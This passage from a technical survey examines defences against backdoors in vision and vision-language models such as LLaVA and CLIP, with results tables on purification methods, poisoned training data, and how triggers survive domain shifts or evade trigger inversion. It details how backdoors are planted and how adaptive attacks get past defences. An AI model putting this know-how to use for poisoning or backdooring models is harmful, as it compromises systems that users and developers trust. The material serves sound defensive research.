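Next, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained adapter on the 64 clean examples for eight steps and finds the top ten directions of that update too. Eight steps are far too few to produce a good captioning model, but the main directions settle early. After two steps, the method already identified nearly the same suspicious directions as with a fully trained clean adapter (cosine similarity above 0.97).

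The method then measures the angles between the two sets of directions. An angle near 0° means the two updates share a direction, and one near 90° means a direction in the poisoned update is almost absent from the clean one. When Yang and colleagues compared the top five directions of poisoned and clean updates, most angles were below 30°, but one exceeded 70° in each of the six attacks. The poisoned updates were no larger than the clean one, but fine-tuning had redirected a small part of each towards the trigger. Yang and colleagues call this direction hijacking.

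OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions as the columns of a matrix D and subtracts their part of the update:

W_purified = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

Suppose a layer has two inputs and fine-tuning changed its weights from (1, 0) to (4, 2), an update of (3, 2). If the direction of the second input is hijacked, the formula subtracts (0, 2) and leaves (4, 0), so only the second weight returns to its pretrained value. In general, W_purified D = W_pretrained D, so the purified layer responds to hijacked directions exactly as the pretrained layer did.

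This avoids the zero-gradient problem because the subtraction changes the weights directly, whether or not clean images produce a gradient that reaches the trigger weight.

### Results on two models and six attacks

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models captioned COCO photographs or answered questions about photographs from VQAv2. The attacks were a patch trigger, a blended-image trigger, WaNet, ISSBA, VLOOD and TrojVLM. Lyu also describes TrojVLM, which, like VLOOD, attacks vision-language models and inserts a phrase into an otherwise faithful caption.

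The ASR was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each test used 512 images, so zero successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Purifying a LLaVA model took 46 seconds on one graphics card. The default setting failed against an attacker who knew the method and trained the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions, but a stricter threshold of 20° reduced the ASR to zero.

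Performance on clean inputs usually changed little and sometimes improved. On LLaVA backdoored with TrojVLM, the method raised the CIDEr score from 107.66 to 130.08. The largest loss was on the question-answering LLaVA with a VLOOD backdoor, where the score fell from 70.18 to 61.39. A large angle does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because the method also flagged directions in unpoisoned models. It lowered one such model's score from 71.03 to 66.93.

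A control experiment shows that it matters which directions are removed. For the patch trigger on LLaVA, removing the three hijacked directions reduced the ASR to zero. Removing three random directions left it at 70.7% on average, with large differences between runs. Removing the three that best matched the clean update left it at 83.79% and lowered the CIDEr score by almost nine points. However, the hijacked directions don't contain a complete backdoor, since the ASR was low when Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the update.

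### Clean fine-tuning and the surviving update

Yang and colleagues also tried to clean finished VLOOD models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 clean examples, with these results:

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO captions | 81.64% | 28.32% |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 questions | 99.41% | 95.51% |
| Qwen3-VL, COCO captions | 99.80% | 91.02% |
| Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 questions | 100% | 93.95% |

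Clean data alone clearly weren't enough in three of the four cases. The exception was in captioning, but it may reflect a weaker attack more than the task. Its poisoning rate was 10%, compared with 20% in the other three, and its backdoor was the weakest before fine-tuning. Unlike the original VLOOD, these attacks took their poisoned examples from the training set, so the results don't cover backdoors installed with out-of-distribution data.

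To explain why older defences fail, they measured how much of the hijacked update remained:

energy retained = squared size of the update along hijacked directions after the defence ÷ the same quantity before it

Clean fine-tuning and three pruning defences (Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP) all retained at least 93%, and some increased the amount. OrthoPurify retained at most 17%.

This comparison favours OrthoPurify by construction because the ratio measures the part of the update that OrthoPurify deletes. A trigger can also stop working while retention stays high. Fine-Pruning retained almost all of this energy but reduced the patch trigger's ASR on LLaVA captions to 0.59%. The backdoor may have been dormant, and a relearning test supports this. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR, while the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The test didn't include a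 never-poisoned adapter, so it doesn't show whether relearning after OrthoPurify is as slow as learning the backdoor would be in a clean model.

### When the clean examples come from elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then purified the same two poisoned LLaVA captioning models with clean examples from different sources. Before purification, the CIDEr scores were 121.48 for the patch backdoor and 107.66 for TrojVLM. The table gives the scores afterwards.

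| Source of clean examples | Difference from the original data | CIDEr, patch | CIDEr, TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 125.85 | 130.08 |
| Flickr30k | Different photographs | 111.80 | 122.37 |
| COCO, short captions | About 4 words per caption instead of 10 | 112.03 | 121.21 |
| VQAv2 | Short answers to questions instead of captions | 119.29 | 108.63 |

The ASR was 0% with all four sources for both attacks. The mismatch affected only clean utility, and with Flickr30k the patch model lost almost ten CIDEr points. This is probably because mismatched examples produce a different clean update, so OrthoPurify wrongly classifies some useful directions as hijacked and removes them. The trigger's direction should still stand out, because none of the sources contains the trigger. The method would be more likely to fail if ordinary fine-tuning on the defender's data also used that direction.

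This is good evidence that OrthoPurify doesn't need data from exactly the same distribution, but the range of images was narrow. VQAv2 and the set with short captions both use COCO photographs. Only Flickr30k has different images, and those are also everyday photographs. A hospital that had only X-rays with which to purify a general captioning model would face a much larger shift.

The experiment changed the defender's data but still used triggered test images from COCO, so it doesn't show whether the trigger would stay inactive on paintings or satellite images.

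### CLIP as a judge of training labels

OrthoPurify can manage with so few examples because the pretrained adapter already provides a clean starting point. Some defences rely on a public model even more heavily. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, consider a defender who has the whole poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are clean. They use CLIP to separate them. For each training image x with label y, the defender computes

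mismatch score = −log(probability that CLIP gives to y for x)

An image of a frog labelled "aeroplane" gets a high score. This score misses clean-label attacks, so the defender also examines the suspect network after five epochs of training. Because networks learn triggers quickly, an unusually low training loss at that point is another warning sign.

The method ranks all the examples by both measures and divides them into probably clean, probably poisoned and uncertain groups. It then retrains the network on the probably clean group. On the probably poisoned group, it pushes the network away from the assigned labels and penalises the KL divergence from CLIP's probabilities. Many of these images contain the trigger, so training the network to match a clean CLIP model on them directly counteracts the backdoor.

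On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average ASR of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. Average ASRs on CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet were 1.0% or lower. The method needed both the guidance from CLIP and the clean examples. Without the KL term, which provides that guidance, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 53.5%. Training with the KL term alone left an ASR of 33.3% and an accuracy of only 34.1%.

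Here the equivalent of defence-data shift is a task that CLIP performs poorly on. Xu and colleagues ran three attacks on each of 17 datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of digits from house-number photographs, CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, barely above the 10% expected by chance. After the defence, the BPP attack still had an ASR of 100%. The other two attacks had ASRs of 0.1% and 8.6%, because the defence could identify many of the poisoned examples from the suspect network's own losses.

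CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate for the defence to work. It classified only 32.6% of traffic signs correctly, yet no attack on them had an ASR above 0.7%. Even a wrong answer can help if it shows that the assigned label is implausible. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee success, since BPP still had an ASR of 12.4% on a dataset of pet breeds where CLIP was right 87.3% of the time.

### Trusted encoders and plausible responses

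*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test-time defence that doesn't need the suspect encoder's weights or training data. It relies on the hypothesis that large vision models trained independently come to represent images in similar ways. If the suspect encoder places a picture near "aeroplane" while trusted encoders represent it as a frog, the disagreement suggests that someone has manipulated the suspect encoder.

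The embeddings of different encoders aren't directly comparable, so the defence trains a network to relate them. One version learns to distinguish embeddings of the same image from embeddings of different images, and its score can flag a suspicious input. Another version corrects the input's embedding. In training, it adds noise to the suspect encoder's clean embeddings and learns to restore them using the trusted encoders' embeddings of the same images. At test time, it moves a triggered image's embedding towards the one it predicts from the trusted encoders' embeddings.

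With two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the correction reduced the average ASR of seven attacks on image-only encoders from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. The correction worked less well against the Noisy-Alignment attack, whose ASR was still 18.15%. For two attacks on CLIP, the ASR was 0%.

The defence still needs clean images to learn how the embeddings correspond. Chen and colleagues used a part of ImageNet that the attacker had not used, then tested on ImageNet, so the clean data differed little from the test data. They also built a version that uses a text encoder as the reference. It learned from captioned web images in CC3M and, they report, remained effective on ImageNet. Neither version removes the backdoor from the encoder's weights, so every image has to pass through the trusted encoders as well.

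*BYORn* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model to protect fine-tuning on untrusted data. It replaces training responses that are implausible under the pretrained model, given the image and question, with responses that the model generates. For example, replacing the caption "you have been hacked" on a picture of a motorcycle breaks the association between the trigger and that phrase. *BYORn* reports that this improves robustness, including against attacks designed to evade it, while preserving performance on clean tasks. The defender doesn't need a separate clean dataset, but the pretrained model has to be able to detect poisoned responses. An attack that changes only a few words of a good caption should be harder to detect this way than one that replaces the whole caption.

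### If the pretrained model is poisoned

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) calls CLIP-style models a prime target for backdoor attacks because their image encoders are also used in larger systems such as LLaVA. A public model may therefore be no cleaner than the one the defender wants to repair.

If the reference model has the same backdoor as the suspect model, the loss cannot correct it, as in the two-class example. A reference model with a different trigger may still be useful, because it will probably respond normally to the suspect model's trigger.

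Xu and colleagues tested the defence with a poisoned CLIP model in three cases: its trigger differed from the suspect network's, the two models shared a trigger but not a target, or they shared both. The ASR after the defence was at most 0.6% in every case, for both the suspect network's trigger and CLIP's own. When the models share both trigger and target, CLIP does not flag the false labels, so the protection must come mainly from the check for unusually low losses in the suspect network. But they tried only a simple patch, which that check detects easily. BPP succeeded completely on SVHN, where CLIP gave no useful guidance and the loss check also failed. A poisoned CLIP model with a trigger of that kind could plausibly cause the same failure on an ordinary dataset.

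Chen and colleagues gave the Platonic Defense four references and assumed that an attacker could corrupt some of them:

| Corrupted references | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 or VLM2Vec alone | 0% | 59.0–60.0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 25.7% | 32.7% |
| Two, not including SigLIP2 | 0–0.5% | 49.5–52.7% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 46.2–78.2% | 4.3–8.0% |
| Three, not including SigLIP2 | 3.9% | 34.9% |
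| Three, including SigLIP2 | 67.9–96.0% | 0.3–0.4% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

Using several references clearly helps, but the defence must have relied heavily on SigLIP2, because corrupting it alone did more harm than corrupting the other three together. The default version has only two references, one of which is SigLIP2, so it is probably more exposed than the version in this test. In most of the bad cases, the defender could at least detect a problem from the loss of clean accuracy.

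OrthoPurify cannot remove a backdoor that was already in the pretrained adapter, because it only subtracts parts of the update and that backdoor is in W_pretrained. The defender therefore needs a clean earlier version of whichever component the attacker changed. Yang and colleagues had such a version when they tested an attack on LLaVA's image encoder, and OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with 2.73% in a clean model. *BYORn* would presumably fail differently, since a pretrained model with the same backdoor could rate the attacker's response as plausible or even generate it as the replacement.

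*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) presents a defence for cases where the encoder, the training set or both may be poisoned. The defence first selects a small set of training examples to treat as clean, then uses them to find the parts of the encoder that still work normally. It uses those examples and parts to identify more clean data as training continues. The experiments cover five attacks on encoders and seven on training sets. The defender does not have to trust the public encoder, but a mistake in choosing the first clean examples could affect every later step.

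## Whether a trigger still works on images from another domain

The experiments in the previous section changed the defender's data but mostly tested the trigger on familiar kinds of image. Content shift means putting the trigger on images from another domain, where it can fail even if the model has no defence. A low attack success rate (ASR) on these images may therefore have nothing to do with the defence, and few studies include the measurements needed to tell whether it does.

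### How the restyling experiment worked

Liang and colleagues, whose Expressionist experiment came up earlier, ran the most detailed study of content shift. They poisoned the captioning model OpenFlamingo.

Liang and colleagues imitated an attacker who has no images like the user's. They redrew captioned training pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can alter an existing picture to fit a text prompt. They prompted it for vibrant colours, simplified forms and expressive brushwork to make the Expressionism set, and for muted, cold colours and fine detail to make the Realism set. They chose a medium strength of alteration so that the new pictures kept some features of the originals. They then added a trigger to 5% of the examples, paired those with answers about a banana, and trained OpenFlamingo on the whole set. The test images were ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K.

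The researchers measured the shift by using CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, then comparing the scores of the original and restyled sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two sets in the share of scores below any given value. It is 0 when the scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The restyled sets had values of 0.604 and 0.597, a large shift by this measure, compared with at most 0.392 for sets where they reworded the questions or answers instead. But the KS statistic only captures how restyling changed the match between images and text, so two very different styles could get the same value.

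### Which triggers survived

The study covered six image attacks. BadNets used a 16×16 patch of noise at a random position, and Blended mixed a noise image into the whole picture at 20% opacity. LowFrequency added a pattern that changed gradually across the picture, WaNet warped the picture, and InputAware generated a different pattern for each image. DualKey combined special words in the question with a patch optimised against CLIP.

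The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO. In the first two columns of results, all the training images were restyled. In the other columns, the training set also contained some of the original images.

| Trigger | All Expressionism | All Realism | 98% Expressionism | 90% Expressionism | 20% Expressionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.68% | 14.32% | 87.56% | 92.63% | 99.52% |
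| Blended | 99.20% | 98.42% | 97.85% | 99.32% | 99.54% |
| LowFrequency | 51.48% | 1.00% | 76.72% | 90.08% | 90.52% |
| WaNet | 0.84% | 0.86% | 0.98% | 3.38% | 83.18% |
| InputAware | 32.70% | 7.50% | 33.25% | 32.03% | 55.08% |
| DualKey | 97.36% | 39.94% | 99.34% | 63.96% | 1.20% |

The Blended trigger worked on nearly every photograph, whichever style the model had learned it from. WaNet almost never worked with either style, and BadNets mostly failed. Results on Flickr30K were similar, with attack success rates of 12.60% and 22.50% for BadNets and 98.70% and 96.90% for Blended.

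Models trained only on restyled images still captioned photographs almost as well as models trained on the originals, with CIDEr scores on COCO of about 82 to 84, compared with about 87. The BadNets attack success rate fell by more than 80 percentage points, so a general inability to handle photographs doesn't explain the failures.

Liang and colleagues summarise each attack with a generalisation score, which compares the ASR on the user's images with the ASR on the attacker's:

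score = user's ASR ÷ attacker's ASR, capped at 1

The paper's printed formula subtracts the two rates in the wrong order and would give BadNets a perfect score of 1. The ratio above matches the reported scores, such as 0.08 for BadNets on COCO after Expressionist training. The score helps to separate attacks that were already weak from attacks that the shift weakened. InputAware has an ASR of 32.70% under the shift and a score of 0.61, so its ASR without the shift was only about 54%. But the score can't replace the ASR, because an attack that succeeds on 10% of images in both domains also scores 1.

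They conclude that the Realism set was further from the original data and therefore harmed the attacks more. The results for LowFrequency and DualKey fit this conclusion, but BadNets was more effective after Realism than after Expressionism. The KS values for the two sets were also nearly the same.

The DualKey results are too erratic to support a conclusion about style. In Liang and colleagues' mixtures with the Realism set, DualKey's attack success rate was 91.20% when 80% of the images were restyled, 1.24% at 98% and 39.94% at 100%. A steady effect of style wouldn't produce such swings. Liang and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the difference between 97.36% and 39.94% could be largely chance.

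### A few ordinary images keep the patch working

BadNets still succeeded on 92.63% of COCO photographs when 90% of the training images were Expressionist, and on 85.96% when 90% were from the Realism set. At 98%, the success rates were 87.56% for Expressionism and 44.50% for Realism. The rate declined more gradually with Realism, whereas with Expressionism it collapsed only when the last 2% of ordinary images were removed.

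The likely reason is that some of the remaining originals also carried the trigger. A few examples of the patch on ordinary pictures could be enough for the model to learn to respond to it regardless of style. WaNet needed many more such examples, and its ASR was already down to 11.40% with 80% Expressionist images.

The complete failure of the patch therefore looks like an extreme case. An attacker who collects images from the web will usually get some that resemble the user's, and a small share may be enough for the patch to work. But in a specialised domain such as medical imaging, an attacker without access to scans may have no suitable images.

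Liang and colleagues found that the poisoned models responded to the patch on restyled images, though usually not on photographs. A user who tested such a model only on photographs would probably miss the backdoor, which could become active when someone submitted a painting.

### Two explanations for the differences

Liang and colleagues' first explanation is that a trigger carries over better if it is distinctive and doesn't depend on the image's content or on a particular model. Blended adds the same noise to every picture, whereas WaNet warps the existing picture, so its trigger may look quite different on a painting and on a photograph. They also tested three triggers on images with noise, blur, altered brightness or snow. Attack success rates were 95% to 100% for Blended, 3% to 50% for LowFrequency and 22% to 24% for InputAware, which agrees with this explanation.

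The BadNets trigger does not work on images from another domain. Its patch is as independent of the image as Blended's noise, but the two triggers had very different results. They also cover different amounts of the picture, and the experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of independence.

Triggers optimised against a model are a further problem for this explanation, because some of them carry over too. DualKey sometimes did so almost perfectly. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the trigger of BadCLIP, the attack on CLIP discussed earlier, on four unusual image sets, including sketches. The trigger's ASR against the undefended model was above 99% on all four. Independence from the model may help a trigger carry over, but it clearly isn't necessary.

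The second explanation is that the trigger and the image's content both influence the output, and the attack succeeds only if the trigger outweighs the evidence for the true class, as in the two-class example. Liang and colleagues support this with maps of which image regions influenced the model's answer. On photographs, the BadNets patch still had some influence, but the rest of the picture had more. Kong and colleagues also argue that a backdoor in CLIP activates only if the model gives enough attention to the trigger, and that ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP only partly reduce this attention.

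Such maps can't show why the balance changed. The model may have recognised the patch less well on photographs, or it may have found stronger cues in the photographs' content. For their other evidence, Liang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they shortened or lengthened the training answers and used CLIP to compare how the match between images and text changed for clean and triggered examples. The change favoured the trigger in WaNet and other attacks, but WaNet failed under the image shift, so this evidence doesn't explain the results for restyled images.

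A new trigger based on both ideas places distinctive yellow ovals over the image regions most important to the correct answer. Its generalisation score averaged 0.682 across three models and both styles, compared with 0.318 for BadNets. This fits the competition explanation, since covering the content should weaken the evidence for the right answer. But the new trigger differs from BadNets in pattern, size and position, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered. BLIP-2 also showed the opposite result in one of the two styles, with BadNets scoring 0.94 and the new trigger only 0.21.

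Competition is the more useful explanation for judging defences, because under it a domain shift can strengthen the attack as well as weaken it. The first explanation only predicts how much effectiveness a trigger will lose.

### Smaller shifts and a stricter measure

Attacks usually weaken much less when the two datasets are similar. After training on COCO, VLOOD's trigger worked on nearly all Flickr8k images. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) used mismatches between an image and its text as the trigger. When the attack moved between two sets of visual questions, from VQAv2 to GQA, the ASR typically dropped by 4% to 20%.

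*BackWeak* (2025) took a teacher model poisoned on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds shrunken ImageNet pictures. The teacher's accuracy on clean images fell to 64.58%, but the attack remained highly effective, even in students distilled on CINIC-10. A backdoor can therefore keep working after a shift that badly damages normal recognition.

A larger shift had the opposite effect in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which studied backdoors that stay hidden in a pretrained encoder until the user fine-tunes it. After the encoder was fine-tuned on the house-number digits of SVHN, the trigger changed 45.22% of predictions to the target on other SVHN images, but only 1.07% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so the difference in how the images look was enough to disable most of the attack.

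These percentages use a stricter measure than ordinary ASR. Jin and colleagues exclude images of the target class, as other careful studies do, and count a success only if the model predicted a different class before they added the trigger. The second condition matters under content shift because a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images and sometimes wrongly predicts the target class even without the trigger.

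Tests on tissue slides show how misleading the usual attack success rate (ASR) can be. The model classified slides as "tumour" or "no tumour", and the attack's target was "no tumour". On slides from a hospital not used in training, an older attack called Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.02% when the count included slides that really had no tumour, and 1.89% when it excluded them. A researcher who relied on the first figure would conclude that the backdoor had partly survived the move to a new hospital, when it had almost no effect there.

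### When a failed trigger looks like a working defence

If a defender purifies the OpenFlamingo model that contains the Expressionist BadNets backdoor and then measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% on COCO, the defence has lowered the ASR by less than three percentage points, because the undefended model's ASR on COCO is 7.68%. With a Blended trigger, an ASR of 5% would be strong evidence that the defence works.

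Even a perfect defence couldn't show a clear benefit in the BadNets test, because the domain shift leaves so little of the backdoor to remove. The test needs a trigger that still works on the shifted images when the model is undefended. If only a fragile trigger is available, the researcher also has to test the defence on images from the attacker's domain, where the backdoor still works.

If the attack success rate (ASR) after a defence is higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, the reason may be that the undefended attack is stronger on unfamiliar images, rather than that the defence is weaker there.

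Liang and colleagues list the lack of an in-depth study of defences as a limitation, but they suggest training fewer of the model's weights as a precaution. They trained about 3 million weights in LLaVA, compared with about 1 billion in OpenFlamingo, and none of the eight attacks they tried on LLaVA had an attack success rate above 3.2%.

The attacks never succeeded on LLaVA, so this isn't a test of purification. It also compares two different models, without a LLaVA run that trained more weights. In the earlier experiments with OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues installed working backdoors in a newer version of LLaVA by altering only its small adapter, so training few weights doesn't reliably prevent poisoning, though it may make it harder in some settings.

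### Purification tested on sketches and difficult photographs

Few published studies test purification under content shift. The clearest results come from the repulsive prompt tuning study, which also reports results for the undefended model on every image set. Readers can therefore tell whether an attack failed because of the defence or because the trigger doesn't work on those images.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned a public CLIP model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 captioned web images, 1,500 of which carried a trigger. They then compared CleanCLIP with their own defence, RVPT. RVPT leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small number of trainable vectors, called prompts, to the deeper layers of the image encoder. It trains these on 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class with the loss

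classification error + 2 × similarity to the poisoned model's features

The first term keeps the features that the classifier needs, while the second pushes the features away from their poisoned state, as Perturb and Recover does. The features that respond to the trigger should therefore lose their influence.

They ran both defences on ImageNet and four variants of it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-V2 as a new set of photographs collected in a similar way, and ImageNet-Sketch as sketches of the same 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R contains artistic and other non-photographic renditions. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard to classify because of unusual objects, viewpoints or backgrounds. The table shows the results for a BadNets patch.

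| Test images | Clean accuracy, undefended | ASR, undefended | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.04% | 82.69% | 23.79% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.39% | 86.55% | 31.38% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 41.73% | 92.11% | 26.54% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet-R | 67.11% | 66.63% | 32.99% | 0.76% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.47% | 92.97% | 59.11% | 1.64% |

The patch worked on all five sets, unlike in the restyling experiment. One plausible reason is that the poisoned images came from varied web images, whereas the restyled training sets had a single style.

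The results without a defence also support the competition explanation. Across the five sets, the patch's ASR was higher where the model's clean accuracy was lower. When the model recognises an image's content poorly, that content provides less evidence against the trigger's target class. This is only a correlation over five sets, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have fewer classes than the others, which affects their accuracy figures.

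CleanCLIP stopped about 71% of the patch attacks that had succeeded without it on both ImageNet and the sketches, 50% on ImageNet-R and only 36% on ImageNet-A. A change of style therefore did not always weaken the defence, which worked as well on sketches as on ImageNet. It worked least well on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, even though sketches look much less like photographs. The two-class example would predict this result for a backdoor that the defence has weakened but not removed.

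CleanCLIP prevented a much smaller share of the attacks on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Its ASR is only about nine points higher on ImageNet-R, but this difference understates the loss of protection because the trigger was also weaker there in the undefended column.

CleanCLIP worked better against the blended trigger, whose ASR after the defence was at most 3.18% on any of the five sets. It hardly affected BadCLIP, whose ASR was still 85.62% to 98.18%. RVPT did far better against BadCLIP, but its protection also weakened on unfamiliar images. The ASR rose from 2.76% on ImageNet to 6.75% on ImageNet-R and 12.84% on ImageNet-A. The undefended attack succeeded almost every time on all three, so the ASR rose because the defence was less effective.

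RVPT lowered ASRs on difficult images, but it also greatly reduced clean accuracy on them. On ImageNet-A, the accuracy of the model poisoned with the patch fell from 31.47% to 16.52% after RVPT, while on ImageNet it fell by less than half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues explain that RVPT teaches the model to ignore features that weren't useful on its training images, and some of those features matter on other images. A defender who checked accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet photographs would not notice this loss.

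## Whether removal covers triggers that differ from the training trigger

A defence that stops the trigger used in training may leave variants of it working, even on images like those in the training data. The size of this problem depends on how many variants activate the backdoor and which of them the defence affects.

### How much a trigger can change and still work

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trigger can change before the backdoor stops working, using ten attacks on CIFAR-10. In images with the trigger, they searched for the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that made the network give a different label. The average size of this change is the trigger effective radius, and a large radius means that the backdoor responds to a wide range of variations on the trigger. They found that backdoors often tolerated more noise than normal recognition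 did, and they attribute this to most triggers being simple.

How well a backdoor tolerates changes to its trigger also depends on the kind of change. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in a fixed position as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Brightening its grey pixels had no effect, but darkening them lowered the ASR sharply.

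Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar asymmetry when they varied the size, opacity or distortion of triggers in seven attacks. Backdoors trained on weak triggers usually responded to stronger ones, but those trained on strong triggers often failed with weaker ones. Training on both weak and strong triggers largely removes this weakness. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a single training opacity had an attack success rate of 10.61% at its worst test opacity. Mixing faint and fully opaque triggers in the training data raised this worst-case rate to 92.77%.

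The asymmetry could matter after purification. In the two-class example, halving the trigger weight to 3 left a familiar image with a margin of 4 − 3 = 1 under the training trigger. If a stronger version of the trigger raised t from 1 to 1.5, the margin would be 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 and the attack would succeed, but a defender who tested only the training strength would miss it.

### Why tolerance helps defenders who reconstruct triggers

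Neural Cleanse and similar defences use trigger inversion, which starts from an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it until adding it to clean images makes the model assign most of them to one class. The pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger exactly. It can be any pattern that the backdoor responds to, and one is easier to find when the backdoor responds to a wide range of patterns.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified one-dimensional function, the search is more likely to end at the best solution when the region around it is larger. Consistent with this, the trigger effective radius accounted for about 60% of the variation across the ten attacks in how well Neural Cleanse distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones. Ten attacks are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible.

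Once defenders have reconstructed a working trigger, they can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for CLIP models that a supplier has adapted by prompt tuning. Fine-tuning on the reconstructed trigger reduced the ASR of the attacker's real trigger to below 10% on out-of-distribution images, so the removal carried over even though the two triggers differed.

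A backdoor's tolerance for altered triggers can also make it harder to remove. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) found that the 3×3 patterns recovered by inversion formed a continuous set, and that many of them had a higher attack success rate than the original trigger. If the set is wide, a single reconstructed pattern may be far from the attacker's trigger, and a model fine-tuned on that pattern may still respond to others in the set. The paper therefore proposes a generative model of the whole set.

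An attacker can make trigger inversion harder by narrowing the range of triggers that activate the backdoor. Zhu, Tang and colleagues did this by adding training images that carried noisy copies of the trigger but kept their true labels. In one test, Neural Cleanse then did little better than chance at identifying the backdoored networks. The narrower range also means that fewer variants of the trigger work, so a defence has fewer to miss.

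### One training trigger and a family of unseen ones

In the *Lilith* experiments, Feng and colleagues tested the strict form of trigger shift, with one trigger in training and a family of unseen variants at test time. They chose the variants using a separate model and separate data, without access to the victim's network. They then measured

trigger generalisation gap = ASR of the training trigger − average ASR of the unseen family

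and set the gap to zero if the family did better. A small gap means that the backdoor works almost as well with unseen triggers. After a defence, the gap is informative only alongside the two ASRs, since it is also zero when every trigger fails.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 classifier with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Dataset | ASR, training trigger | ASR, unseen family | Gap in points |
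|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 3.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.7% | 98.9% | 0.8 |
| SVHN | 98.5% | 98.1% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 |

Feng and colleagues tested 75 combinations of dataset, network type and poisoning rate. The family's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90.0% in all of them, and the largest gap was 5.4 points.

They explain this by the features of triggered images. Images with the training trigger cluster around a centre in feature space, where the target class's score exceeds every other score by some margin. A variant's reach is the distance from this centre to the variant's own centre, plus the radius that contains nearly all images with that variant. Suppose that no class's score changes by more than L for each unit of distance. The variant then succeeds on nearly all images if

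2 × L × reach < margin

The factor of 2 allows for the target's score falling while a rival's score rises. With L = 1 and a margin of 6, a variant is guaranteed to work if its reach is below 3. A variant centred 1 unit away with a radius of 1.5 has a reach of 2.5, so it will work. One with the same radius centred 2.5 units away has a reach of 4 and may or may not work.

A trigger variant is certain to work if its features stay within the decision margin that the training trigger created. Two triggers can look quite different and still meet this condition. Feng and colleagues did not estimate L for their networks, so the condition explains the results but can't be used to predict them.

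Another of their experiments supports the role of features. On CIFAR-10, random variants from the permitted range had an average ASR of 75.0%, compared with 93.5% for only those whose features resembled the training trigger's. Variants from outside the range had an ASR of 10.1%, which they describe as near chance. That would be chance level only if they had counted target-class images, which they say they exclude, so these variants may still have worked on some images.

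These results come from an attack designed to generalise, with a training trigger optimised to produce tightly clustered features. Feng and colleagues report that most earlier attacks lost more of their attack success rate under the same test, so the small gaps shouldn't be taken as typical of backdoors.

The results table also lacks a never-poisoned network. This matters because, in their re-activation study, Zhu and colleagues found that slightly altered triggers often fooled clean CIFAR-10 classifiers too. They optimised those alterations against the network under attack, whereas *Lilith*'s variants were not optimised this way, so the problem may be smaller here.

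### Which defences stopped the unseen family

If the feature-based explanation is right, a defence that moves the whole cluster out of the target class's region should disable the training trigger and its close variants. Other patterns may still reach that region if the defence only teaches the network to ignore one pattern of pixels.

Feng and colleagues plot the family's ASR after several defences and describe a similar difference. Methods that clean each incoming image generally left a higher ASR but reduced accuracy only slightly. Three methods that change the model's features or the link between trigger and label lowered the ASR more, but often reduced accuracy more as well. These were Feature Shift Tuning, SSL-Cleanse (which repairs image encoders trained without labels) and DBD (which changes training so that the network first learns features without labels).

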